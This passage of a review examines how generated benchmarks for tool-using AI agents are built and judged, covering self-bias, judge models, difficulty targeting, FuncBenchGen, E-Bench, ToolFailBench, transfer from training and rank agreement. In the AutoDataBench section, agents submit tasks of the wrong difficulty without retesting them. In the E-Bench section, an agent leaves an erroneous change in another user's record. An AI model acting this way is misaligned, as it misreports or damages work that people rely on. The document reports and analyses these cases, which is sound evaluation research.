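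The self-bias formula from the previous section shows the same reversal. Calculated over the five agents tested with both users, Gemini-3-Flash's self-bias on the airline tasks is −0.18 when Gemini-3-Flash plays the user and +0.21 when GPT-5.2 does. In retail and telecom, it is between −0.21 and −0.35 with both users. So in five of the six comparisons, Gemini-3-Flash did relatively worse on the tasks that Gemini models wrote.

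One possible explanation is that Gemini-3-Pro picks tricks that fool models like itself. The verifier should have the opposite effect, since Gemini-3-Flash must be able to solve every task with hints. For this explanation to hold, the effect of the tricks would have to be larger than the effect of the verifier.

Gemini-3-Flash may also have started with an unusually high score. It came first, or tied for first, on the hand-made tasks in five of the six comparisons, and the top model on one test tends to do relatively worse on any new one. Qwen-32B's results also fell sharply, so large falls weren't limited to the Gemini family. With only 50 airline tasks, each airline score has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points.

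Keren and colleagues also compared Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 as rewriters. Two agents' success rates were 36% to 55% lower on tasks rewritten by Gemini-3 than on the originals, and 16% to 37% lower on tasks rewritten by GPT-5.2. They chose Gemini-3 because it made the tasks harder. The choice of rewriter has a large effect on scores, but these ranges alone don't show whether each rewriter's tasks were hardest for agents from its own model family. Keren and colleagues also say they have not yet established how much the results depend on the model that writes and verifies the original tasks.

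In a smaller experiment, the model that wrote the tasks was not one of their targets. GPT-5.4 wrote 50 tasks for AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, and the harder versions targeted Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On those versions, Gemini-3-Flash's success rate fell by 34 percentage points and Claude's by 30, compared with 24 and 30 for two DeepSeek models that weren't targets. The targets' success rates fell by an average of five points more, or two to three tasks, with one run per agent. Being targeted may have lowered success rates slightly, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

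Some hardening was necessary in AppWorld, because all four agents solved between 84% and 86% of GPT-5.4's original tasks, too narrow a range to distinguish them. The same agents had scored between 42% and 88% on 24 of AppWorld's own tasks.

A developer can also control difficulty before writing a task, by choosing the sequence of tool calls that solves it. In TASTE, average success was 13 to 20 points lower on tasks with long solutions than on tasks with short ones. In the airline and retail domains, it was 16 to 31 points lower on tasks with a high share of calls that change the database. This method doesn't require a model to predict which tasks another model will fail.

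### Having models grade whole benchmarks

In an August 2026 IBM study, Koren and colleagues use model judges to compare entire benchmarks. They define four measures that require neither running an agent nor having a human-written benchmark for comparison.

Two of them measure consistency. A judge rates from 1 to 10 how well a task's expected behaviour, meaning what the agent should do, fits the user's situation. It also rates how well that behaviour follows the company's policy. The third measure, complexity, is the average number of policy rules that the user's requests violate. The fourth is policy coverage, defined as

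coverage = (rules that at least three tasks violate) / (all rules in the policy).

Koren and colleagues count violations because almost every task touches on most of the rules, so counting relevant rules would give nearly any benchmark close to full coverage. By their count, a customer at the airline desk who wants a refund on an active booking helps cover the refund rule, but one who cancels first does not.

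To get benchmarks of different quality for testing the measures, the researchers ran the IntellAgent pipeline with five generator models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three Llama models with 70, 8 and 1 billion parameters. Each model wrote 100 airline tasks and 95 retail tasks, for a total of 975. GPT-4o handled the final construction steps for all of them, including building the databases, because the weaker models couldn't complete those steps reliably. The comparison therefore covers only the scenarios and expected behaviour that each model wrote.

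The judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2 Flash. Koren and colleagues predicted that the benchmarks from GPT-5.4 and Claude would score highest, followed by those from the two larger Llama models and then the one from the smallest. This prediction ranks one benchmark above the other in eight pairs. All the airline results matched it, as did 92% of the retail results on average.

Two of the judges rated benchmarks they had written. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2 Flash wrote none of the benchmarks and still ordered every airline pair and 88% of the retail pairs as predicted.

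Koren and colleagues also tested the measures by introducing deliberate mismatches. Consistency fell steadily as they swapped the expected behaviour among 20%, then 40%, 60% and 80% of the tasks. The policy scores dropped when they judged airline tasks by the retail policy and vice versa. This shows that the judge can detect gross mismatches, which are much easier to spot than a subtly wrong answer key.

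One author then rated 50 tasks by hand. The table shows how well each judge's ratings agreed with the author's, measured by Kendall's τ_b, where 1 is perfect agreement on the order of the tasks and 0 is no relationship.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the user's situation | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Fit with the policy | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Number of violations | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

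Ignoring ties, a value of 0.32 means the judge and the annotator ordered about 66% of task pairs the same way, and 0.67 means about 84%. Guessing would give 50%. The agreement is better than chance but moderate, and it is weakest for the ratings a developer would use to find faulty tasks.

The agreement may also overstate how well the judges separate good tasks from slightly flawed ones. The 50 tasks came from all five generators, so some of the agreement could come from recognising the smallest Llama model's poor tasks. There was only one annotator, so nobody knows how closely two people would have agreed. That annotator was also an author who helped to design the measures, and so wasn't an independent check on them.

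### Why a human-written benchmark scored badly

Koren and colleagues also applied the measures to the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench, a hand-made benchmark that corrects errors in earlier versions of τ-bench. Its scores were close to those of the benchmarks written by the two smallest Llama models. For fit with the user's situation, Claude gave it an average of 3.50 and GPT-5.4 gave it 4.54. For fit with the policy, Claude's average was 5.28 and GPT-5.4's was 3.80.

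Koren and colleagues attribute the low consistency scores to a difference in detail. The expected behaviour in τ³-bench usually gives only the outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation. The stronger generators described the whole procedure, including what to ask the customer and when to get confirmation. Under the judge's instructions, a missing required step is a violation, so a short answer key loses points even if it is correct.

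The judges might also prefer text written by models. The results can't rule this out, because the human-written benchmark was also the one with short answer keys. To separate the two explanations, people could write full procedures for the τ³-bench tasks, and a model could shorten the procedures for the generated tasks to their outcomes. If scores rose for the lengthened keys and fell for the shortened ones, the difference in detail would be the cause. If the human-written versions still scored lower at the same level of detail, a preference for model-written text would be more likely.

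The authors' explanation is the stronger of the two for now because it follows directly from the instructions. Under either explanation, the scores can't show that the answer keys in τ³-bench are worse. In one generated task, the agent is expected to offer travel insurance after the booking, which the policy forbids, and to change a passenger's name without asking for confirmation. Gemini 2 Flash gave this task a 6 for fit with the policy, above both averages for τ³-bench, although judges may use the scale differently.

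The judges found 0.38 to 0.60 violations per task in τ³-bench, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 in the best generated benchmarks. The level of detail in the expected behaviour doesn't explain this gap, because the violation counts don't use the expected behaviour. Some of the gap may come from a change in method, since the judges didn't see the database for τ³-bench. They could therefore miss a request that is forbidden only because the database lists the ticket as non-refundable. But τ³-bench's hand-made tasks may well contain fewer violations, which isn't necessarily a fault, because most real customers don't try to break several rules in one call.

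A pipeline that chose tasks by these measures would therefore favour tasks with long answer keys and customers who break many rules. The measures are more useful for pointing people to possible faults, because the judge gives reasons for each rating.

### Whether stronger models write better benchmarks

Koren and colleagues' main test assumes that more capable models write better benchmarks. They argue that their results support this assumption, but the argument is partly circular because they also used the assumption to decide which order of scores was correct. The human ratings and the deliberate damage are separate evidence that the judges detect some differences in quality.

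Research on question writing supports a weaker version of the assumption. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), eight models each made 44 attempts to write a mathematics question that would withstand criticism from the other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in 18% of its attempts and GPT-4o in 84%, while GPT-5.2 and three other strong models always succeeded. The models' ratings as question writers had a correlation of 0.69 with their ratings as answerers.

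However, a model's skill at answering questions didn't fully determine its skill at writing them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o scored almost the same on a 2025 mathematics contest (5.8% and 7.5%) but differed widely in how many valid questions they wrote. Very weak models are poor writers, but once several models write only valid questions, validity can't be used to tell which of them writes the better test.

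Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, found a weaker correlation of about 0.37 between how well models answer questions and how well they design tests. They had models write more than 16,000 questions in computing, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. One of their measures, discrimination, is high when models that do well overall are also more likely to get a question right. Llama 4 Maverick came second out of six for discrimination, even though the filters removed 10.9% of its questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 5.0% but came fifth.

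Zheng and colleagues also found that models that wrote more faulty questions tended to write less discriminating ones (a correlation of −0.62). They conclude that many tests look hard because their questions are invalid or ambiguous. This is a good reason not to choose a generator because its tasks produce low scores. But the correlation comes from only six models, and it weakens to about −0.15 without GPT-5-mini, which did best on both measures.

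### Aiming for a chosen difficulty

Writing a valid task is easier than writing one of the right difficulty. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that write training tasks. Each agent received an existing task and records of six attempts at it by a target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent had 45 minutes to write a new task that the target would solve one to four times in six attempts.

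Five agents wrote two new tasks for each of 24 originals, covering terminal work, scientific computing and business software. Only 14.6% to 25.0% of the tasks had the right difficulty. The small number of attempts explains little of this low rate, because a task that the target solved exactly half the time would fall in the accepted range 87.5% of the time.

The target model was also one of the five models that wrote tasks, and it had the highest share of tasks in the range, at 12 of 48. This is weak evidence that a model can judge its own limits, because several of the others had 10. Seven of the 12 tasks also failed the quality checks. Luo and colleagues link the model's result to staying close to the original task, which is an easy way to keep the difficulty similar.

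Records of the agents' work show that they misjudged difficulty in several ways. Some agents ran the target once, made a large change based on the result and submitted the task without testing it again. Others added a condition that made the task hard, then made it easy again by spelling out the condition in the instructions for fairness. The agents also tended to add steps or tighten tolerances instead of making the decisions harder.

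More time seems to help. With 180 minutes, Kimi-K3's overall score, which combines difficulty with the quality checks, rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The longer runs also used a higher reasoning setting, which may explain part of the increase. The cost of each usable task hardly changed, going from $11.88 to $12.62.

A benchmark needs tasks across a range of difficulties instead of in one narrow band, so its developer has an easier job than these agents did. But the results suggest that a developer can't rely on a model's estimate of how hard its own tasks are, and has to run agents on them. If a single model does all the test runs, the tasks will be fitted to its strengths and weaknesses. Using several models from different families, and leaving them out of the final ranking, reduces that problem.

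## Which abilities the generated tasks call on

A task with a correct answer key and suitable difficulty can still test the wrong ability. It may omit part of the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, or require something unrelated to it.

The airline desk's tasks leave many abilities untested. Every tool works, and Mara knows exactly what she wants. An agent that gives up whenever a search times out could therefore get a perfect score. Some benchmarks fill particular gaps. ToolMaze includes broken tools, and WildToolBench includes untidy requests.

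If `search_flights` accepted dates only in the form "12JUN" and its documentation didn't mention this, agents would fail for a reason unrelated to customer service. Scoring that accepts only the task author's route to the answer has the same effect. Zhu and colleagues cite two real cases. Limits on how often agents could contact WebArena's websites kept them from finishing tasks, and in another evaluation, unstated assumptions about answer formats lowered scores by 5.3%.

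Tasks that leave out relevant abilities tend to make scores too high, and tasks that require unrelated ones tend to make them too low. When a benchmark has both faults, the errors may not cancel out, because they can affect different agents.

### A hidden graph with adjustable difficulty

FuncBenchGen, from *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025), reduces tool use almost entirely to the dependencies between calls. The agent gets a list of functions, some starting values and the name of a target variable. It has to find the target's value by calling functions in the right order, without seeing the graph that connects them.

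A program generates new functions for every test, with names such as `func_yep`. The agent has to infer how the functions connect from artificial type labels. If `func_yep` produces a value of "type_beo with subtype_dej" and `func_ayj` takes a value with the same two labels, the output of the first function is an input to the second. Each function returns the correct three-digit number if all its inputs are correct, and otherwise returns a random wrong number with no error message.

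The experimenter sets the depth of the solution and the number of functions it needs. Depth is the number of arrows on the longest chain leading to the target. The program builds a chain of that depth and attaches the remaining required functions to it. It then adds distractors, which are functions the solution doesn't need. Connected distractors accept a value from the solution path but don't help reach the target, while disconnected ones accept no values from that path.

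Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 with up to 40 distractors and allowed at most twice the necessary number of calls. The table shows the success rates of three of the models, averaged over all depths and distractor settings.

| Functions needed | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.5% | 46.5% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |

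Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake, which explains much of the decline. If GPT-5 handled each function correctly 94% of the time, it would complete about 73% of the tasks with five functions, 53% of those with ten and 28% of those with twenty. Its actual results were lower for ten and twenty functions, so each step was also harder in longer tasks.

Depth affected success rates even when the number of functions stayed the same. With ten functions, GPT-5 succeeded nearly 90% of the time at a depth of 1, where nine functions feed the target directly, but less than 30% of the time at depths of 4 to 8.

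Distractors lowered success rates the most when they were connected to the solution. On tasks with five required functions, GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time without distractors. The published averages imply a rate of about 57% when all the distractors were connected, and 79% when half or none of them were. The 80% figure comes from only 20 runs, but the difference between 57% and 79% is large.

### Losing track of values

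Maekawa and colleagues also classified every faulty call. For each of the seven models, at least two thirds of these calls used a value the agent hadn't obtained yet. Nearly all the others used the wrong value for a variable whose correct value the agent had already obtained. Calls to functions that don't exist, or with the wrong number of inputs, were rare. The models could write a well-formed call but often failed to track which values to use in it. In one run, GPT-5 gave a required function the output of a distractor, although it had obtained the correct value four calls earlier.

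The number of faulty calls can be misleading on its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 235 and GPT-5 made 6,054, but Gemini made so few because it stopped after about one call in its failed runs.

Several models did better when each function returned its own output plus a list of all the values the agent had obtained so far, including wrong ones. On tasks with five required functions and either connected distractors or none, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The list contained no new information, so the original score partly measured how well the model kept track of values it already had. The change made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. Maekawa and colleagues tested it only on FuncBenchGen.

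GPT-5 also needed enough time to reason. At the minimum reasoning setting, it succeeded less than 20% of the time whenever there were distractors, even when the task required only five functions.

### What the control is worth

This control makes narrow conclusions more trustworthy. If connected distractors lower the score while everything else stays the same, the distractors caused the drop. Because the names are random and the tasks are new, a model can't succeed by remembering a familiar API.

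Depth isn't perfectly separated from branching. With a fixed number of functions, a deeper graph has fewer branches, and at the maximum depth it is a single chain. GPT-5 and two other models did slightly better near that maximum than at middle depths, which suggests that branching also makes tasks harder.

The same control makes FuncBenchGen a poor guide to work in general. An agent can't tell what a tool does from a name like `func_yep`, as it could from `find_customer`. Maekawa and colleagues defend the random wrong outputs by arguing that real APIs can also fail silently, but many APIs report errors that an agent can use to correct itself. These features may make FuncBenchGen harder than ordinary tool use.

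Other features make FuncBenchGen easier. It has no customer to question and no policy to follow, and the right sequence of calls never depends on what a function returns. GPT-5's 15% success rate on tasks with twenty functions could therefore overestimate or underestimate its success rate on office tasks with twenty steps.

In a further test with 40 required functions, GPT-5 succeeded less than 10% of the time even with disconnected distractors. The test measured how models handle 40 necessary calls, which is much harder than choosing a few tools from a long list. It doesn't support Maekawa and colleagues' conclusion that the best models aren't ready for the large sets of functions on existing MCP servers, because a server can offer 40 tools when a typical request needs only three.

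### E-Bench and the information the agent has to find

The tools in *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) have meaningful names, and the tasks have a recognisable purpose. The 323 tasks are modelled on three products of the Chinese company Tencent: the game Honor of Kings, QQ Music and Tencent Meeting.

The environments were built before the tasks. For each product, the database tables were arranged in a graph of dependencies, in which, for example, albums depend on artists and songs depend on albums. A language model filled the tables in that order, so that no song could refer to an album that didn't exist. Scripts then repaired errors such as impossible dates. The three databases have 76,317 rows in total, and each supports about a hundred tasks. An agent can therefore explore records unrelated to its task, which it couldn't do in a database written for one request.

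To write a task, Claude Opus 4.7 explored a copy of the database with direct queries and code, made a change and described that change as a user's request. The change became the gold solution. The agent under test can use only the product's own tools for actions such as searching for songs or booking a meeting room.

This creates what Zheng and colleagues call an information gap. The request keeps details a user would know, such as the name of a playlist, but replaces facts from the database with the rule that selects them. For example, a user asks for "the unavailable songs in my favorites" instead of listing the songs. The agent has to find all of them before it changes anything. The agent can look this information up, unlike the missing date in the faulty version of Mara's task.

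Three models, including Opus 4.7, then attempted each task with the same direct access, and at least two had to reproduce the change. Their success shows that the request leads to the stored result, but not that an agent without direct access can find the necessary facts. The test results suggest that an agent can do so for most of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 92.6% of them at least once in three attempts when it could also run code but had no direct access to the database.

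With only the product tools, Kimi-K3 scored highest, averaging 73.79% over three attempts per task. It solved 87.62% of the tasks at least once but only 58.82% all three times. A company that lets an agent change live records would care more about the 58.82% figure.

In E-Bench's main comparison of 11 models, agents made about 60 tool calls per task and succeeded 54.6% of the time. GPT-5 succeeded only 15% of the time on FuncBenchGen tasks that required 20 calls. The models on E-Bench are newer, but the tasks also differ, since many of the 60 calls are independent lookups rather than steps that depend on earlier results. The number of calls alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

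A realistic task can still require an unrelated skill, as one failure shows. A player asked the agent to mark a friend with a star. The tool had a field called `a_star_b`, and the agent took "a" to be the player, who was "b" in that record. It later set the correct field, `b_star_a`, but didn't undo the first change. Failing the agent was fair because it had left a wrong star in someone else's friend list, but part of the difficulty came from deciphering a field name.

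### Letting the agent write code

Zheng and colleagues also ran a version called E-Bench-Code, in which agents could write Python programs that call the product tools. The average number of tool calls fell from about 60 to 16, because one call could now run a program that replaced many separate calls, such as one that checks a thousand songs in a loop.

Every model's score rose, but the size of the gain is slightly uncertain. Zheng and colleagues describe the tasks as unchanged, yet most of the percentages they published for the code version are possible with 284 tasks but not with 323. The fairest comparison uses the 265 tasks for which they give every model's results in both versions. On those tasks, 12 models gained about eight percentage points on average. The table shows five of these models.

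| Model | Product tools only | With code | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 71.5% | 75.8% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.8% | 75.3% | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.3% | 79.9% | 10.6 |
| Grok-4.5 | 64.7% | 66.7% | 2.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 44.0% | 59.1% | 15.1 |

Opus 4.8 moved from third place to first although the models and requests were the same, so the score measures a model together with its interface. If a company's agent will be able to run code, the scores with code are the relevant ones, and the ranking without code could lead the company to choose the wrong model.

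Zheng and colleagues conclude that code helps more with computation than with reasoning, but their full results support this only weakly. The average gain from code was 10.6 points on tasks that filter records by several conditions and 7.6 points on tasks that require exact judgements about limits or rankings. That gap is small, and each task is labelled with between two and three abilities on average, so the same task can count towards both figures.

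The interface also matters on human-written tasks. An agent's harness is the program that gives the model its instructions, runs its tool calls and determines when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code.

### Different failures behind the same score

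A single success rate also doesn't show why agents fail. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) distinguishes between causes of failure using 1,000 short questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Soni doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote the questions, so the results are evidence about artificial tests in general rather than model-written ones.

For 750 of the questions, the agent needs a tool, which returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers. For example, a tool might give a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. An agent that answers $180 has ignored the tool. The other 250 questions are controls that the agent should answer without a tool, such as a request to explain a financial concept.

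Two judge models and a program classify each answer, and the majority decides. The last column of the table gives percentages of the control questions, and the other columns give percentages of the questions that need a tool.

| Model | Used the result correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented details | Called a tool on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
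| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B have the same success rate, but Claude ignored results more often and Qwen skipped the tool more often, so a developer would need a different remedy for each.

The models differ even more on the control questions, which don't need a tool. Llama-3.1-70B's success rate is close to Qwen2.5-7B's, but it called a tool on 78% of the controls. Soni calls this an "Always-Call" pattern, but Llama called a tool on only 76% of the questions that did need one. Whether a question needed a tool had almost no effect on whether Llama called one, a fault the benchmark would have missed without the controls. Llama answered 8.9% of the controls correctly without a tool, compared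 with 98.0% for Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about the same size.

Requiring exact wording can also lower scores. The scoring program checks whether the answer contains the expected value, so it can reject a correct paraphrase. By the program's labels alone, the 19 models used tools correctly 71.1% of the time on average, compared with 75.0% when the judges also voted.

ToolFailBench doesn't test whether an agent can recognise when a tool is wrong, which matters in practice. Under the instructions for the finance questions, the tool's result counts as the truth even if it seems surprising, and the agent must report it, though it may add a warning. An airline, by contrast, would want its agent to question a €1 fare from Oslo to Rome. A high score is evidence that an agent follows a trusted tool, but little evidence of how it would treat a faulty one. The questions also take a single turn, so they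 don't test whether an agent can combine several tools or recover from a mistake.

### Whether practice on synthetic tasks helps elsewhere

Several teams have trained models on generated tasks using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. They found that this improved scores on other benchmarks, which suggests that the generated tasks test more than patterns specific to the model that generated them.

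For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company DeepSeek trained one version of its model only on synthetic agent tasks. This raised its scores substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, while training only on coding and search tasks brought no improvement. So the synthetic tasks taught abilities that the coding and search tasks did not.

In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics and search problems, both with and without about 15,000 synthetic tool-use tasks. In the full version of the tool-use tasks, the request leaves out important details, and the agent has to ask a simulated user for them.

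| Training | Average on τ²-bench's three domains |
|---|---|
| None | 18.8% |
| Mathematics and search only | 28.8% |
| With tool tasks that state all the details | 28.7% |
| With tool tasks that leave details out | 43.3% |

Training on the tool tasks improved results on τ²-bench only when the tasks left details out. τ²-bench's simulated customers also withhold details, so the training exercised one of the abilities the benchmark tests. This result is good evidence that the synthetic tasks teach a real skill, at least with simulated users. It also shows that omitting one demand from a task can remove most of its value for training.

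*Agent World Model* (2026) tests transfer more widely. Its pipeline starts with the names of 100 scenarios and generates 1,000 environments with their own databases and tools. The table compares an eight-billion-parameter model before training, after training on some of these environments, and after training with EnvScaler, a rival method.

| Training | BFCL v3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
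| None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |

EnvScaler produced the largest gain on τ²-bench but lowered the other two scores. *Agent World Model* suggests this is because EnvScaler builds on existing tasks that may overlap with τ²-bench. Nobody has confirmed the overlap, but the result shows why a gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of a general skill.

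The Agent World Model tasks never require the agent to refuse, and the training penalised refusals. As a result, the trained model's score on BFCL's test of whether a model avoids inappropriate function calls fell from 76.4 to 70.8.

Another team later obtained similar gains by training on about 2,000 of the same tasks (*Rufus-Air*, 2026). Scores rose by 9.8 points on τ²-bench's retail tasks and 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas. Scores in mathematics, science and coding stayed level or rose slightly.

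Generated tasks may be too faulty for a test but still useful for training, because a model can learn from the tasks that are possible. Two judge models found bugs in 74% and 83% of a sample of 100 Agent World Model environments, and estimated that the bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible.

The benchmarks that measure transfer may also share the training tasks' style. Many synthetic training tasks have an invented database and a simulated customer, as τ²-bench's tasks do. The overlap is greater in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), where the training and test tasks both come from MCP-Bench's generation pipeline, which uses o4-mini to write tasks. Some of the test servers are new to the agent, but a gain on those servers could still come from learning how o4-mini writes tasks.

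MCP-Universe is a better check because it uses real servers. The percentages that *Agent World Model* reports on it correspond to 179 tasks, of which the eight-billion-parameter model solved 12 before training and 20 afterwards. A smaller version went from 11 to 12, and a larger one from 15 to 22. These results suggest that some of the skill carries over to real software, but they are too few to show how much.

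## Agreement with human-written tasks and real use

Developers often defend a generated benchmark by showing that it agrees with one people wrote. Agreement can mean the tasks are equally hard, or that both benchmarks rank agents in the same order. Neither shows that the scores predict how agents will do with real customers.

Here are invented success rates for three agents at the airline desk, in percent:

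| Agent | Generated tasks | Human-written tasks | Real callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 91 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 92 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 90 |

The generated tasks are 20 points easier than the human-written ones but rank the agents in the same order, so either benchmark would lead the airline to buy agent A. But with real callers the agents are almost equal, perhaps because most callers want a simple booking that all three can handle. If the agents had scored 60, 70 and 80 on the human-written tasks, the two benchmarks would be equally hard on average but would rank the agents in opposite orders.

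An airline choosing between agents needs a benchmark that ranks them correctly. To decide whether any agent is good enough to use, it needs an estimate of how often the agent will succeed with the airline's own callers. Whether generated tasks are as hard as human-written ones matters mostly to people comparing new scores with old scores.

### How rank agreement can mislead

The usual measure of rank agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

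ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Kendall's τ counts pairs of models instead. It subtracts the share of pairs that the two benchmarks put in opposite orders from the share they put in the same order. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they follow a straight line. None of the three changes if every model scores 20 points higher on one benchmark.

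Three models can be ranked in only six orders. One matches the reference exactly, and two others differ from it only by a swap of two adjacent models, which gives ρ = 0.5. A benchmark that ranked three models at random would therefore reach 0.5 or more half the time. With ten models, it would do so only about 7% of the time.

A benchmark ranks two agents less reliably when their success rates are close. Suppose two agents would succeed on 90% and 50% of all possible tasks. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, the weaker agent would almost never match or outscore the stronger one. If the rates were 60% and 50%, it would do so about 18% of the time. Adding a few very weak models to a comparison can therefore produce a high correlation without showing that the benchmark can separate the strong models, which are usually the ones a buyer is considering.

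The choice of models can greatly affect how well the rankings from two tasks agree. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) is a collection of 62,899 model-written documents for testing library cataloguing. Bommarito used it to compare embedding models, not agents. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. The rank correlation between the same two SHELF tasks was 0.450 across the first nine models, all of them small, and 0.815 across all 24.

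### Evidence from other kinds of test

Bommarito also compared SHELF's model rankings with rankings on two sets of human-written texts, passages from Project Gutenberg books and library catalogue records. The task was to assign each text to one of 21 subjects. The rank correlation was 0.870 with the book passages and 0.765 with the catalogue records. Excluding three weak models lowered the correlation with the catalogue records to 0.655, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.93.

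The two human-written collections had a correlation of 0.958 with each other, which is a useful standard for judging SHELF. Its agreement appears somewhat lower, but the intervals overlap.

SHELF's scores differed from those on the book passages and catalogue records far more than its rankings did. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.88 when Bommarito trained and tested it on SHELF, compared with 0.51 on the book passages and 0.56 on the catalogue records. The name of the subject appeared in the first 200 words of 19.1% of the model-written documents, compared with 6.1% of the book passages. Deleting words that reveal the subject lowered the models' scores on SHELF by about three points but barely changed their ranking.

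Bommarito cites two earlier studies of generated tests. Gill and colleagues (2025) had models write versions of two reading-comprehension datasets. These versions followed the annotation guidelines but were easier for models than the human-written originals. Majurski and Matuszek (2025) found that questions generated from real documents can rank models in the same order as human-curated benchmarks. The two findings are compatible because a generated test can be easier than a human-written one and still produce the same ranking.

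Yuan and colleagues found that their remedies for self-bias raised the average Pearson correlation between scores on generated and human-written questions from 0.655 to 0.833. The averages cover three subjects and two ways of generating questions. The generated scores explained roughly 69% of the variation in the human-benchmark scores, up from 43%. In each of 1,000 repetitions, the researchers drew at least three generators and at least eight reference models from a group of 16, so the result doesn't depend on one small panel.

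Agreement varied with the subject and the method. The correlation rose from 0.786 to 0.939 in mathematics with the better generation method, and from 0.584 to 0.773 in language understanding with the simpler one. Changing the individual questions and labels accounted for only part of the gain. In mathematics, this raised the correlation from 0.786 to 0.837, and pooling questions from several generators in equal shares raised it to 0.922. All these figures come from question-answering tasks.

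### The same questions can rank settings well and models badly

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested whether the answer depends on what a benchmark is comparing. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a set of documents for relevant passages and a language model answers from them. This is closer to an agent's work than plain question answering, but the model doesn't choose or call tools.

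One study used four document collections, each with about 100 human questions, and had GPT-4o write 100 more for each. Two of the human sets came from public datasets. The other two were questions people had asked assistants in use at the software company Pega, with answers that staff had checked or edited.

The first experiment kept the language model fixed and varied the search. The program retrieved one passage, up to five, up to ten, or ten regardless of how poorly they matched the question. Kendall's τ between the rankings from generated and human-written questions averaged 0.84 over the four collections when van Elburg and colleagues scored answers with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference answer. Two other measures of similarity to it gave 0.67.

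For four settings, a τ of 0.67 means five of the six pairs are in the right order. A random order would do at least that well one time in six, so the result on any single collection is weak evidence. Agreement across four collections is more convincing, but the comparison was fairly easy. Systems that retrieved more passages usually did better, so even a rough test could get much of the order right.

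The second experiment kept the search fixed and compared five language models. This time the models ranked very differently on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, and some correlations between the two rankings were close to zero or negative. This may be because GPT-4o wrote the generated questions and was also one of the models compared. But the rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use GPT-4o's reference answers, so the questions themselves probably contributed.

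The generated questions were usually more specific and technical than the human ones. They were also easier. The best-matching passage was enough to answer most of them, while the human questions often required several passages. The average τ was only 0.08 on the measure of whether the search had put useful passages first.

Developers of agent benchmarks usually want to compare models, but a generated benchmark that correctly ranks four versions of one agent might still give the wrong ranking for agents built on different models.

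### How SynAE compares generated and real tasks

*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) applies these comparisons to agents that call tools over several turns. The framework takes a real dataset and a synthetic one, each with instructions, tool calls and final answers, and measures three properties of the synthetic data.

Validity is the share of tasks whose stored tool calls or answers do what the user asked. A language model judges this unless the developer has a program to check it. On 100 synthetic tasks, the default judge, Mistral-7B, agreed reasonably well with human labels (a kappa of 0.61).

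**Fidelity** is the synthetic data's similarity to the real data. Some measures compare the texts, for example by length and by how closely each reply relates to the instruction before it. Others compare how often each tool appears, how many calls each task needs, and which tool tends to follow which. Wang and colleagues make this last comparison using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose that after a flight search, the real tasks continue with a booking 80% of the time and another search 20% of the time, while the synthetic tasks continue with each 50% of the time. The distance is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3.

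Wang and colleagues also assess fidelity by comparing agents' results. They run several agents on both datasets and calculate the average absolute difference in success rates and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

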